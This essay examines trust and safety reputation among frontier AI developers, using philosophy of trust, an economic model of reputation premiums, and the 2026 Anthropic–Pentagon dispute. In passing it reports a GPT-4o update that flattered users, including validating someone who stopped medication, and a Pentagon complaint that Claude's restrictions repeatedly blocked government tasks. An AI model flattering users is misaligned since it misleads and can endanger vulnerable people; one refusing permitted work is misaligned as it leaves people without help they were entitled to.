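# Trust and reputation for safety among frontier AI developers

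## Who has to trust whom in frontier AI, and for what

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The best known outside China are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outsiders see the released models but little of how the companies make, test and secure them. Customers, investors, employees, governments and the public therefore have to decide how far to depend on companies they can only partly observe, and the companies face the same decision about each other.

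OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later restructured to raise more capital, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Battle of the AI brands*. In 2021 Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues and founded Anthropic. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders were concerned that OpenAI, under Sam Altman, was not on a path to develop AI safely. That is the founders' account, and OpenAI's view is that releasing models quickly and widely brings in feedback that makes them safer. The two companies have competed and quarrelled since. The other three developers have different origins. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and later merged it with an in-house research group. Meta built its models inside its existing social-media business, and Elon Musk, one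 of OpenAI's founders, set up xAI in 2023.

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first company devoted solely to frontier AI to list its shares on the Nasdaq. At $83 a share, the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock-market debut. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The stock closed 17% higher on its first day. OpenAI may go public as early as 2027.

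### Trust, reliance and reputation

Trust is the willingness to depend on another party whose conduct one cannot fully observe or control. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) similarly defines trust for management research as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, in the expectation that they will do a particular thing that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor them. A person who risks nothing has no need to trust. Trusting also means leaving the other party some freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, beyond a certain point, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust them.

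People also rely on things they do not trust. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trust is reliance on another's goodwill, and that only someone who trusted can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on any concern for them. Shoppers who no longer trust a grocer may still buy from him because they know that poisoned food would ruin his profits. A business relies on a model's developer in the same way if it buys the model on the reasoning that the developer would lose money by mishandling customer data.

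She also described trust as a relation with three parts, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the motive was kind. This is awkward for any company that says its purpose is the good of humanity, because good intentions do not determine how much anyone has entrusted to it.

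In *Internet Capital*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2004) argued that a customer trusts a supplier when the two have a continuing relationship and the customer is confident that the supplier values it enough to look after the customer's interests, even without goodwill. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest" because the supplier's interests come to contain the customer's.

Both accounts have known weaknesses. People seem to trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, which counts against Baier's account. Against Hardin's, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them around to fantasise about. He protects enough of their interests to keep them but ignores the one they do not know he is violating, yet he passes Hardin's test. Hardin's account is still easier to apply to a company, which plainly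 can have an interest in repeat business, whereas it is hard to say what a company's goodwill would be beyond that of its staff. But as with the employer, a developer's wish to keep its customers gives it little reason to avoid harms they cannot see.

Trustworthiness is the competence and commitment that would justify depending on a party, whether or not anyone does. Mayer and colleagues divided it into three parts: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a developer may build excellent coding models but be poor at protecting them from theft. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster apart from any profit, and it is the hardest part to attribute to a business. Integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable, and people judge it largely by whether a party's actions match its words.

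Both leading rivals have given observers reason to debate their integrity. OpenAI changed its original nonprofit structure to raise money. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to release models if it could not guarantee that it would mitigate their risks properly, citing pressure from competitors. Neither change proves bad faith, but each gives outsiders reason to trust that company's next promise somewhat less.

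Reputation is what others believe about a party's likely conduct, based on its record and on reports about it. Reputation affects trust but is not the same thing. A hospital may think well of a developer and still keep patient records away from its models because too much is at stake. A firm with no alternative may use a developer's models even though it thinks badly of the developer.

Once these notions are separated, "more trust" looks like a poor goal. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, called it a stupid aim and said she wants more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, she pointed out that the people who benefit from misplaced trust are those in the business of duping others. Opinion polls do little to help people place trust well. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that she cites, 90% of British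 respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said so of journalists, but a patient cannot judge a particular doctor from those figures. Better evidence is hard to get because untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

An invented case shows why these terms need to be kept separate. Suppose a developer publishes careful safety reports and customers trust it because of them, but its managers skip the tests that the reports describe. The developer has an excellent reputation but isn't trustworthy. The customers' trust may be justified, because they followed good evidence, but it isn't well-grounded, because they trusted the wrong company. On Baier's view, the managers have already betrayed these customers, before any harm comes of it. On Hardin's view, the managers do value the relationship, but as long as no outsider can check what they do, that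 gives them as much reason to hide the skipped tests as to run them.

A developer's rivals might be able to forecast its every move. They know it will match any competitor's release within weeks, and they are sure it would happily see them fail. Rivals can plan around such a company, but they will not give it a safety finding that it could use against them. Mayer and colleagues offer the parallel of a boss who always "shoots the messenger." Everyone can predict his reaction, so nobody brings him bad news. Baier would call this reliance, not trust. Hardin might call it trust if the company behaved predictably because it wanted to keep dealing with those rivals. Some joint work is possible even without trust. Mayer and colleagues note that people cooperate with parties they distrust when someone will punish cheating, when little is at stake, or when the other side's own motives already lead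 it to cooperate.

### Six relationships

In *Foundations of Organizational Trust* (2011), Pirson and Malhotra surveyed 1,298 people in four stakeholder groups, drawn from four organisations. The qualities that mattered for trust varied systematically with how deep a person's relationship with the organisation was and whether the person was inside or outside it. The study did not cover AI companies, but it is a reason to consider each trust relationship separately.

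**Customers** stake their data, their money and whatever work they hand to the model. They can see whether the code runs and whether the answers help, but not how the developer trained the model, how well it secures the model, or what happens to their conversations. OpenAI says that ChatGPT conversations stay private from advertisers while it tests advertising, but users cannot check this. Their main remedy is to leave, which is easy for a chatbot subscriber and expensive for a firm that has built its software around one supplier. Customers in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Unconventional Insights for Managing Stakeholder Trust* said that technical competence strongly influenced how far they trusted a company. Competence is also the quality they can best observe, so their trust may be weak evidence about how a developer trains and secures its models or handles customer data.

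**Investors** have capital at risk and, at a listed company, get detailed accounts. Anthropic's filings show third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Investors cannot take control, however. The Tech Portal reports that the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders cannot outvote either the founders or the trust. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, legally required to balance profit against a stated public purpose. A shareholder who thinks the company is striking that balance badly can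 sell, or sue if the prospectus was misleading, but otherwise has to trust the judgement of people no outside investor can remove.

**Employees** stake their careers and often much of their wealth on the company, and they share responsibility for what it builds. They see far more than any outsider, such as which tests a team ran and who overruled whom. They can object internally, resign or speak in public. Anthropic was founded by employees who had stopped trusting their previous employer. Amodei later said he left because it was "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision.

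**Governments** buy AI models and are responsible for public safety, so they depend on developers in both roles. They rely on what contracts and laws require a company to disclose and on what their own experts find in testing. They have the strongest remedies, because they can cancel a contract, regulate or prosecute. A developer that supplies an army also has to trust it with the model. In February 2026 Anthropic objected to military uses such as autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. The Trump administration publicly cut ties with the company, and within hours OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, claiming to have negotiated safeguards independently.

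**The public** has the least information about developers. People who never use a chatbot may still lose a job to one, or suffer from an attack that a model made easier, and they know only what companies publish and journalists find out. Baier first defined trust as *accepted* vulnerability, and many of these people never accepted theirs. They are exposed to the developers' conduct, which is not the same as trusting them. They can vote, protest and campaign, but this is slow and takes large numbers of people. Investors do notice public opposition. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026) included growing anti-AI sentiment and a possible crackdown by the next Congress among the worries about the listing.

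**Rival developers** have to judge whether a competitor will hold back if they do. A company that slows down alone may lose its market, but if none slows down, all of them bear risks that their own leaders call potentially catastrophic. Rivals can see each other's releases and publications, but not training runs in progress. No court will enforce a voluntary safety pledge for them, so a company that feels cheated can go back to racing, complain in public or lobby for a law. *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (Madhumita Murgia, 2026) argues that each company believes it should be entrusted with powerful AI because its rival is flawed. If Murgia is right, each company justifies continuing partly by its distrust of the others. Rivals can also have financial ties. Google competes with Anthropic and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion.

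### In what sense trust is an asset

Companies often describe trust as an asset, and this is partly right. A developer has to build it through its conduct, often by giving something up, before it sees benefits such as customers who sign without a long inspection or officials who take a warning seriously. A developer can also use it up by releasing a model with less testing than customers assume and relying on its record in place of the missing tests. Trust can also be lost quickly. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy conduct gets the limelight while reliable performance is "nothing to write home about", so one exposed lapse may outweigh years without incident.

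But the developer does not own this trust. A company can sell a data centre, or even its brand, but the brand's buyer cannot be sure the customers will stay. A developer also cannot freely move trust from one use to another. O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus, and a bank that trusts a model to draft letters may not trust it to approve loans. Unlike money, which is gone once spent, trust tends to grow with use if the company honours it.

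A company that loses other people's trust cannot restore it alone, as it could rebuild a burnt-out data centre. It can only become trustworthy and offer people evidence they can use. O'Neill gives the example of the shop where she buys her socks, which she trusts because it has made itself vulnerable to her by accepting returns without asking questions. A frontier developer would have to do something similar on a larger scale, by giving outsiders power over it that it would regret giving if its safety claims were false.

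## When a reputation for safety is worth keeping

A developer gives something up when it grants outsiders that kind of power, and a company run for profit will want to know what it gets in return. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists studied the general question of when a seller who cares only about money will keep a promise that no court enforces. They mostly had everyday products in mind. Their answer applies fairly directly to frontier developers, although it is less encouraging for some kinds of safety than for others.

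### Why honest sellers need a premium

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, imagined a market in which buyers cannot see quality before they pay. Their other assumptions help reputation work, since a buyer who gets a bad product tells every other buyer, and all of them stop buying from that seller for good.

Even then, reputation doesn't keep quality up if competition has pushed the price down to cost. A seller that earns nothing above cost loses nothing when customers leave, and until they do, it can profit by selling poor products at the price of good ones. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot check, so good products disappear even though people would have paid for them.

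Buyers can keep a seller honest by paying a price above cost, because the seller keeps receiving the extra only as long as it delivers the quality it promised. Klein and Leffler compared this extra to "protection money." A sensible buyer in their model therefore distrusts a firm that promises high quality at cost, since that firm would lose nothing by cheating.

High prices attract new competitors, who use up the extra profit by spending on things such as signs, shop fittings and advertising. This spending works as collateral because it would be worthless if customers left. Klein and Leffler extended the point to specialised machinery and to long supply contracts that are hard to exit. Anthropic's large computing commitments may work the same way, to the extent that it would still owe the money if its customers left. But they also give it a strong reason to want revenue soon, which makes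 shortcuts more tempting.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that the premium repays the cost of building a reputation, because a new firm has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers trust it. Once the firm has a good reputation, it can cut quality and still charge the high price until buyers notice. The premium has to be large enough to make this less profitable than maintaining quality.

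### The condition for keeping one's word

Whether a reputation for safety is worth keeping depends on four quantities. P is the yearly premium from being trusted, the profit a developer would lose through lower prices or fewer customers if people stopped trusting it. Even if every developer were trustworthy and earned the same margin, each would still have P to lose, so P is not a developer's lead over its rivals. G is the one-off gain from cutting a corner, for example by skipping six weeks of tests to release a model before a competitor does. The probability that outsiders detect the lapse is q. The discount factor d is what a dollar of next year's profit is worth to the company today, so at d = 0.9 it is worth 90 cents.

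An honest developer collects the premium P every year. Excluding this year's P, which it collects whether or not it is honest, these premiums are worth S = dP + d²P + d³P + ⋯. Each term is d times the one before it, so S = dP + dS, which gives S = P × d/(1−d).

A developer that cuts the corner gains G at once. With probability q it loses S, and otherwise it carries on as before, so its expected loss is q × S. Honesty pays if the gain is no larger than this loss:

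G ≤ q × P × d/(1−d)

The condition is the same for a developer that plans to cut a corner every year until someone notices. Shapiro (1980) derived an equivalent rule in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, an earlier version of the 1983 article. Under that rule, the yearly premium must be at least the interest rate times the cost saved by cheating, divided by the chance that buyers observe the true quality.

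Let P = 1, so that the unit is one year's premium, and suppose outsiders would detect half of all lapses. If d = 0.9, then d/(1−d) = 9, and half of that is 4.5. The developer therefore keeps its word unless the shortcut is worth more than 4.5 years of premium.

Suppose instead that the company expects that some developer will soon get so far ahead that customers' good opinion stops mattering. If it puts the chance of this at one in three each year, on top of the ordinary discount, d falls to 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6. Then d/(1−d) is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.75. A shortcut worth one year's premium is now profitable, even though the customers and the managers' scruples are the same as before.

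If d is again 0.9 but outsiders detect only one lapse in ten (q = 0.1), the threshold is 0.1 × 9, or 0.9. A patient company whose lapses are rarely detected is thus about as tempted to lapse as an impatient one under fairly good scrutiny. If a company is impatient and its lapses are rarely detected, with d = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 0.15, or about eight weeks' premium.

These figures rest on the assumption that customers who learn of a lapse all leave and never return. In the first example, if they came back after three years, the threshold would drop from 4.5 to about 1.2. If instead two-thirds of the premium came from customers who were too tied in to leave, the threshold would be 1.5. Growth has the opposite effect, as Klein and Leffler noted. If the premium grew by 5% a year, the threshold would rise to about 8.6, so a fast-growing developer has more to lose than its current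 profits suggest.

Companies also differ in how much they would lose if they lost trust. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from AI models, so most of it would be at risk. Google and Meta could survive on their other businesses, although a scandal might spread to those too. A developer that has never marketed itself as safe earns little premium from a reputation for safety, so the fear of losing that reputation restrains it least.

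Klein and Leffler showed that if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale, no price premium is high enough to keep the firm honest. The firm will cheat on the last sale because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers know this and won't pay a premium on that sale, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating on the one before it, and so on back to the first. Uncertainty about the date prevents this. Frontier developers do not know when or whether the race will be decided, so they still have some reason to protect their reputations, but that reason weakens as they become more confident that the end is close.

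### Will markets reward safe developers?

The hopeful argument has four premises: buyers value safety, they can observe it, they can switch to a safer supplier, and the developer expects to be around long enough for buyers' decisions to matter. If all four hold, a developer that wants profit will also want to be safe. Anthropic's theory of a "race to the top" relies on something like this. In 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way his company competes could start such a race on safety. In the condition, P depends on how much buyers value safety and whether they can switch, q on how well they can observe it, and d on how long the developer expects to be around. Because these terms multiply, the argument fails if any one premise fails.

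"Safety" here includes both the reliability that customers experience, such as whether a model follows instructions and keeps secrets, and the prevention of rare catastrophic harm to third parties, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. The argument is a good one for reliability but a weak one for preventing catastrophe.

Buyers value reliability. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reports that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure. Anthropic's executives told Kahn that reliability and safety are essentially inseparable. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said customers want a model that does what they asked. This is the company's own account, and it mostly concerns the first kind of safety, since a model that does exactly what it was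 asked can still help someone do harm.

Some buyers care about harm to others, particularly if it could embarrass them. No bank wants its chatbot to explain how to build a weapon. But a bank that chooses a developer with better safeguards against catastrophe pays the whole extra cost itself, while everyone alive shares the reduction in risk. So all of a developer's customers could want the danger to be lower and still buy the cheaper model.

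The difference is larger when it comes to observing safety. Economists sort products by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which people can inspect before buying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only afterwards. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Expert repairs are a standard case. The customer still worries after paying, because the repair may have been unnecessary or may never have happened (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

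Reliability is close to an experience good, one whose quality buyers learn by using it. An opinion column in Observer describes a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, in one widely shared case by validating someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing voices. Users noticed the fault quickly because they experienced it themselves, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had damaged trust. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, showed that better firms end up with more customers even when buyers judge quality imperfectly after use, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. Still, Observer also reports that a billion people now use ChatGPT every month, so the episode does not look much like Klein and Leffler's market, in which every customer leaves.

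Protection against catastrophe is a credence good. Shapiro's 1980 paper mentions safety features as something buyers find hard to detect after purchase. A hospital could use a model for years without learning whether its developer had properly tested what the model would tell a terrorist. The developer also resembles a mechanic who decides what repair a car needs and then charges for it, because it often decides which tests its model needs, runs them and reports the results.

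If the skipped tests would come to light only through a disaster, q is no higher than the chance of that disaster. If skipping them creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and d = 0.9, the threshold is at most 0.001 × 9 = 0.009 of a year's premium, or about three days' worth.

Many business customers can switch AI developers. Kahn describes how the design software company Figma chose Anthropic's Claude for one product while keeping OpenAI and Google models for other features. Kahn also describes how Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, moved some office tasks to Claude because it handled spreadsheets and slides better. Performance drove both choices, so these cases are evidence that buyers can leave, but not that they would leave over safety. Leaving is harder for firms that have built their work around one model. The Observer column treats that difficulty as the developer's reward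 for earning trust, but it would also protect a developer that no longer deserved trust.

The victims of a catastrophe may never have been customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere, and any penalty has to come mostly from courts, regulators or owners. An example from outside frontier AI is the robotaxi company Cruise. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise vehicle, which dragged the victim 20 feet to the kerb. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that a settlement of roughly $10 million followed, along with a fine from California regulators, who concluded that Cruise had been less than truthful about the accident. General Motors closed the company in December 2024. It is hard to say from one case how far the accident caused the closure. It is clearer that the penalties were possible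 because there was an injured person, an identifiable vehicle and a regulator with power over its owner, whereas investigators might never trace a pathogen back to the model that helped to make it.

How long a company expects to be around matters less for reliability, because customers notice faults quickly and many decide every month whether to keep paying. Even an impatient company would lose revenue soon enough to care. But lapses that affect catastrophic risk may stay hidden for years. Suppose outsiders eventually detect half of these lapses. If detection took five years instead of one, the threshold would fall from 4.5 to about 3.0 at d = 0.9, and from 0.75 to about 0.1 at d = 0.6. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded more generally that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards quality only after a delay. A large enough catastrophe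 could also leave no functioning market in which to punish the company responsible.

The condition also has no term for the harm a shortcut could cause. A company that loses its reputation loses at most its own stream of premiums, whether the shortcut endangers ten people or ten million.

A legal minimum can help here, even if it makes nobody more honest. In Shapiro's 1980 model, a seller who cheats saves the difference between the cost of the promised quality and the cost of the worst quality it may legally sell. Suppose a developer would save 1 by dropping all its safety tests, and it breaks its promise if doing so saves more than 0.75, the threshold in the short race above. Without a legal minimum, it drops the tests. If an enforced law already requires half of them, it can save only 0.5, so it keeps its promise about the rest. The drawback, which Shapiro counts as a real loss, is that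 some buyers would have preferred a cheaper and worse product.

A stricter minimum in this model also lowers the value of a firm's existing good reputation, since buyers need less reassurance. According to Kahn, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of playing up threats to win rules that it was best placed to comply with. In Shapiro's model, a firm with a good reputation would lose money from such rules. But the model assumes that every firm has the same costs, so it leaves out the advantage Sacks had in mind.

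### Safety-washing and costly signals

If customers cannot see how safe a developer is, the developer may be able to earn the premium just by claiming to be safe. Critics call this safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the word more narrowly, for presenting advances in capability as progress on safety. This is easy to do because scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general. A developer can train a larger model and announce its higher safety score as an improvement without having done any separate safety work. This doesn't require anyone to lie, and the researchers themselves may mistake the higher score for progress on safety. The paper recommends that creators of new safety benchmarks report how closely scores track general capability.

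Having some honest developers in the market does not solve the problem by itself. In *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, Streb and Torrens (2012) note that dishonest sellers turn language into cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing to make and so carry no information. In their model, adding some honest sellers helps trade only if a further condition, which they call traceability, is met. Talk about danger can also put buyers off. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate customers, but suggests that Amodei's constant warnings may be part of the problem.

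The usual reply is that outsiders should ignore talk and look for costly signals, acts that a less committed company would find too expensive to copy. The idea comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which is about education. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches level y* and 1 to everybody else.

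If the education requirement is y*, a less productive worker who meets it ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than the 1 available without studying when y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 when y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, less productive workers would get 0.5 by studying, so they don't enrol, while more productive workers would get 1.25, so they do. Everyone would meet a requirement below 1, and nobody would meet one above 2.

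A sacrifice, however large, is evidence of a developer's sincerity only if it would hurt an insincere developer more. Outside inspections meet this condition fairly well, because a careful company mainly gives up staff time and some secrecy, while a careless one also faces the consequences of what the inspectors find. A three-month delay is harder to interpret. Sincere and insincere developers lose the same sales, and the delay hurts least whichever company has the most cash or was not ready to release anyway. Outsiders need to ask whether the delays and pauses that developers have offered as evidence of commitment would have hurt an insincere developer more.

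The reply also fails if a company can take the signal back, as Anthropic did when it dropped what CleanTechnica's *Abandoning AI Safety Might Screw Our Cars Up* (2026) calls its core safety pledge. The pledge's value as a signal depended on how much Anthropic would lose by withdrawing it, and Anthropic evidently found that loss acceptable.

A signal may also be about the wrong quality. Spence observed that the same characteristic can be informative for one kind of job and useless for another. A developer with excellent security engineers can obtain a demanding data-protection certificate cheaply. The certificate is good evidence that the developer protects data, but hardly any evidence that it would hold back a dangerous model if a rival were about to release one.

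Klein and Leffler argued that even advertising can be informative, because a firm that has spent heavily on its name has something to lose by cheating. But it loses that investment only if someone finds out. If q, the chance of detection, is 0.1 or below, a developer that cheats will probably not be caught, so an expensive safety campaign is weak evidence that it won't cheat.

Signals can be wasteful even when they work. In Spence's example, studying does not make anyone more productive. If half the workers were of each kind and nobody studied, the employer would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 the better workers keep after paying for their education. Careful developers could similarly spend heavily on proving that they are careful without making any model safer.

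Spence's employer sees how its recruits perform, and stops paying the educated ones more if they turn out to be no better. This feedback keeps education an accurate signal over time, but most people judging AI developers lack it. Customers do get it on reliability, since they find out whether a developer with an impressive safety programme also has a model that works. With catastrophic risk, a careful developer and a lucky one have the same record until someone inspects their internal practices or a disaster happens.

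## What a safety reputation does to sales and investment

If that is right, buyers should reward the kinds of safety they experience themselves and pay little for the rest. Anthropic's business in 2026 offers some evidence. The company lost the US military as a customer because it would not drop two rules on military use of its model. It also annoyed many business customers with a security measure, and then had to describe both problems to investors.

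### The Pentagon dispute

The US Department of Defense began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses." Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch the strike itself. This chronology comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The law firm Willkie (2026) gives a similar account, in which the Pentagon demanded "full, unrestricted access" and Anthropic proposed limited exceptions.

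The Pentagon argued that it could not be sure Claude would do what it was told. According to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas.

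After talks failed in February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for Anthropic to be labelled a supply-chain risk and announced that no firm doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Formal notices followed on 4 March. Amodei replied that the label covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, according to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026). The difference mattered a great deal for sales because an airline that flies soldiers would have to stop using Claude in its call centres under Hegseth's wording, but could continue under Amodei's reading.

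The statute at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may sabotage or otherwise manipulate an information-technology product, for example to spy through it or disrupt it. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government typically reserves the label for companies from adversary countries. He said that if Claude did not suit the Pentagon, the department could simply not buy it.

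The Pentagon had issued two designations under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March. In August she found that the designation before her was invalid under the statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In Washington, the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" in the meantime, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports. On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one.

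The majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so the Pentagon did not have to show hostile intent. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

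On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California win gives military contractors little relief. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises them to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement.

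The refusal was a fairly good costly signal, because a developer that cared only about revenue would have signed, and Anthropic held to its two limits even after the government had threatened much more than one contract. But the refusal concerned only those two uses of Claude, so customers can infer little from it about how carefully Anthropic tests its models. The same firmness also looked like a defect to the Pentagon, since a buyer that wants no refusals has reason to avoid a supplier that will reliably hold to its limits.

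### What the dispute cost

Anthropic supplied most of the available figures on its losses. The company said it could lose billions of dollars to the government's "unprecedented campaign of retaliation," according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. The software vendor AllMind gives a breakdown that it attributes to Anthropic's executives. They said that more than $150 million of annual recurring revenue was at immediate risk and that defence contractors might cut their spending by 50% to 100%. They also listed particular deals:

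- more than $100 million of expected sales lost
- negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million disrupted
- a $15 million deal paused
- a $10 million contract cut to $5 million

Anthropic gave these numbers in a lawsuit in which it needed to show that the designation was hurting it, and they are partly forecasts. The entry about financial institutions is still informative if it is accurate. On Amodei's reading, the designation didn't stop banks from using Claude for their own work, so any bank that hesitated was reacting to the label itself or to the fear of a wider ban. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected this reaction and said in early March that businesses would "put pencils down" on Anthropic projects, according to *Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff Threatens IPO Momentum, Wall Street Warns* (2026).

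Even so, Anthropic's total sales grew very quickly. The table uses figures from the company's filings, as reported by Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* and The Tech Portal. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second-quarter figure.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 145% |
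| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Investors kept backing the company too. They valued it at $380 billion in the funding round before the designation, $965 billion in a private round in May, and about $1.5 trillion at its November listing, counting shares it may still have to issue.

The executives may still have been right about the losses, because a loss of several billion dollars can be hard to see in the revenue of a business growing this fast. If the designation had cost Anthropic $3 billion by the end of September, revenue for the nine months would have been about $36 billion without it, compared with the actual $33 billion. Growth would have looked extremely fast either way.

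The dispute may also have won Anthropic some customers, particularly among people who admired its stand or disliked OpenAI's decision to sign its own Pentagon deal within hours. These customers could be worth more than their subscription fees. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic's filing describes individual users as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine" because they go on to press for Claude at work. App downloads and uninstalls are a poor measure of this effect, because the apps are free and people can delete one in anger and reinstall it a week later. A better measure for both companies would be how many paying subscribers who switched that spring were still paying months later, and how many of them persuaded their employers to switch too.

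### Why sales growth does not settle the question

It is hard to credit Anthropic's reputation for the second quarter's 145% growth, because growth fell to 47% in the next quarter even though a federal judge had just vindicated the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, attributes the slowdown mostly to the products. He thinks users disliked several of Anthropic's models, its data-retention rules put some buyers off, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in those months. This is one commentator's reading, but it shows that many things changed at once.

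Much of the growth also came from customers who had already chosen Anthropic. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that a group of existing customers was paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, even after subtracting those who had left. A software company that uses Claude for more of its coding can add a lot to this figure without reconsidering whether it trusts Anthropic. The New Republic reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue, so a decision by either can noticeably affect the total. Sales also depend partly on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell Anthropic's models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports Anthropic's warning that such companies could favour their own competing models in pricing or placement.

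Comparing similar groups of customers would give a better estimate of how much the designation reduced sales. Suppose second-quarter sales rose 60% among defence contractors and 140% among comparable firms with no military work. The gap of 80 percentage points would be a rough measure of the designation's effect, because a better model or a lower price would have raised sales to both groups. But that effect would reflect a government threat, not how much buyers value safety.

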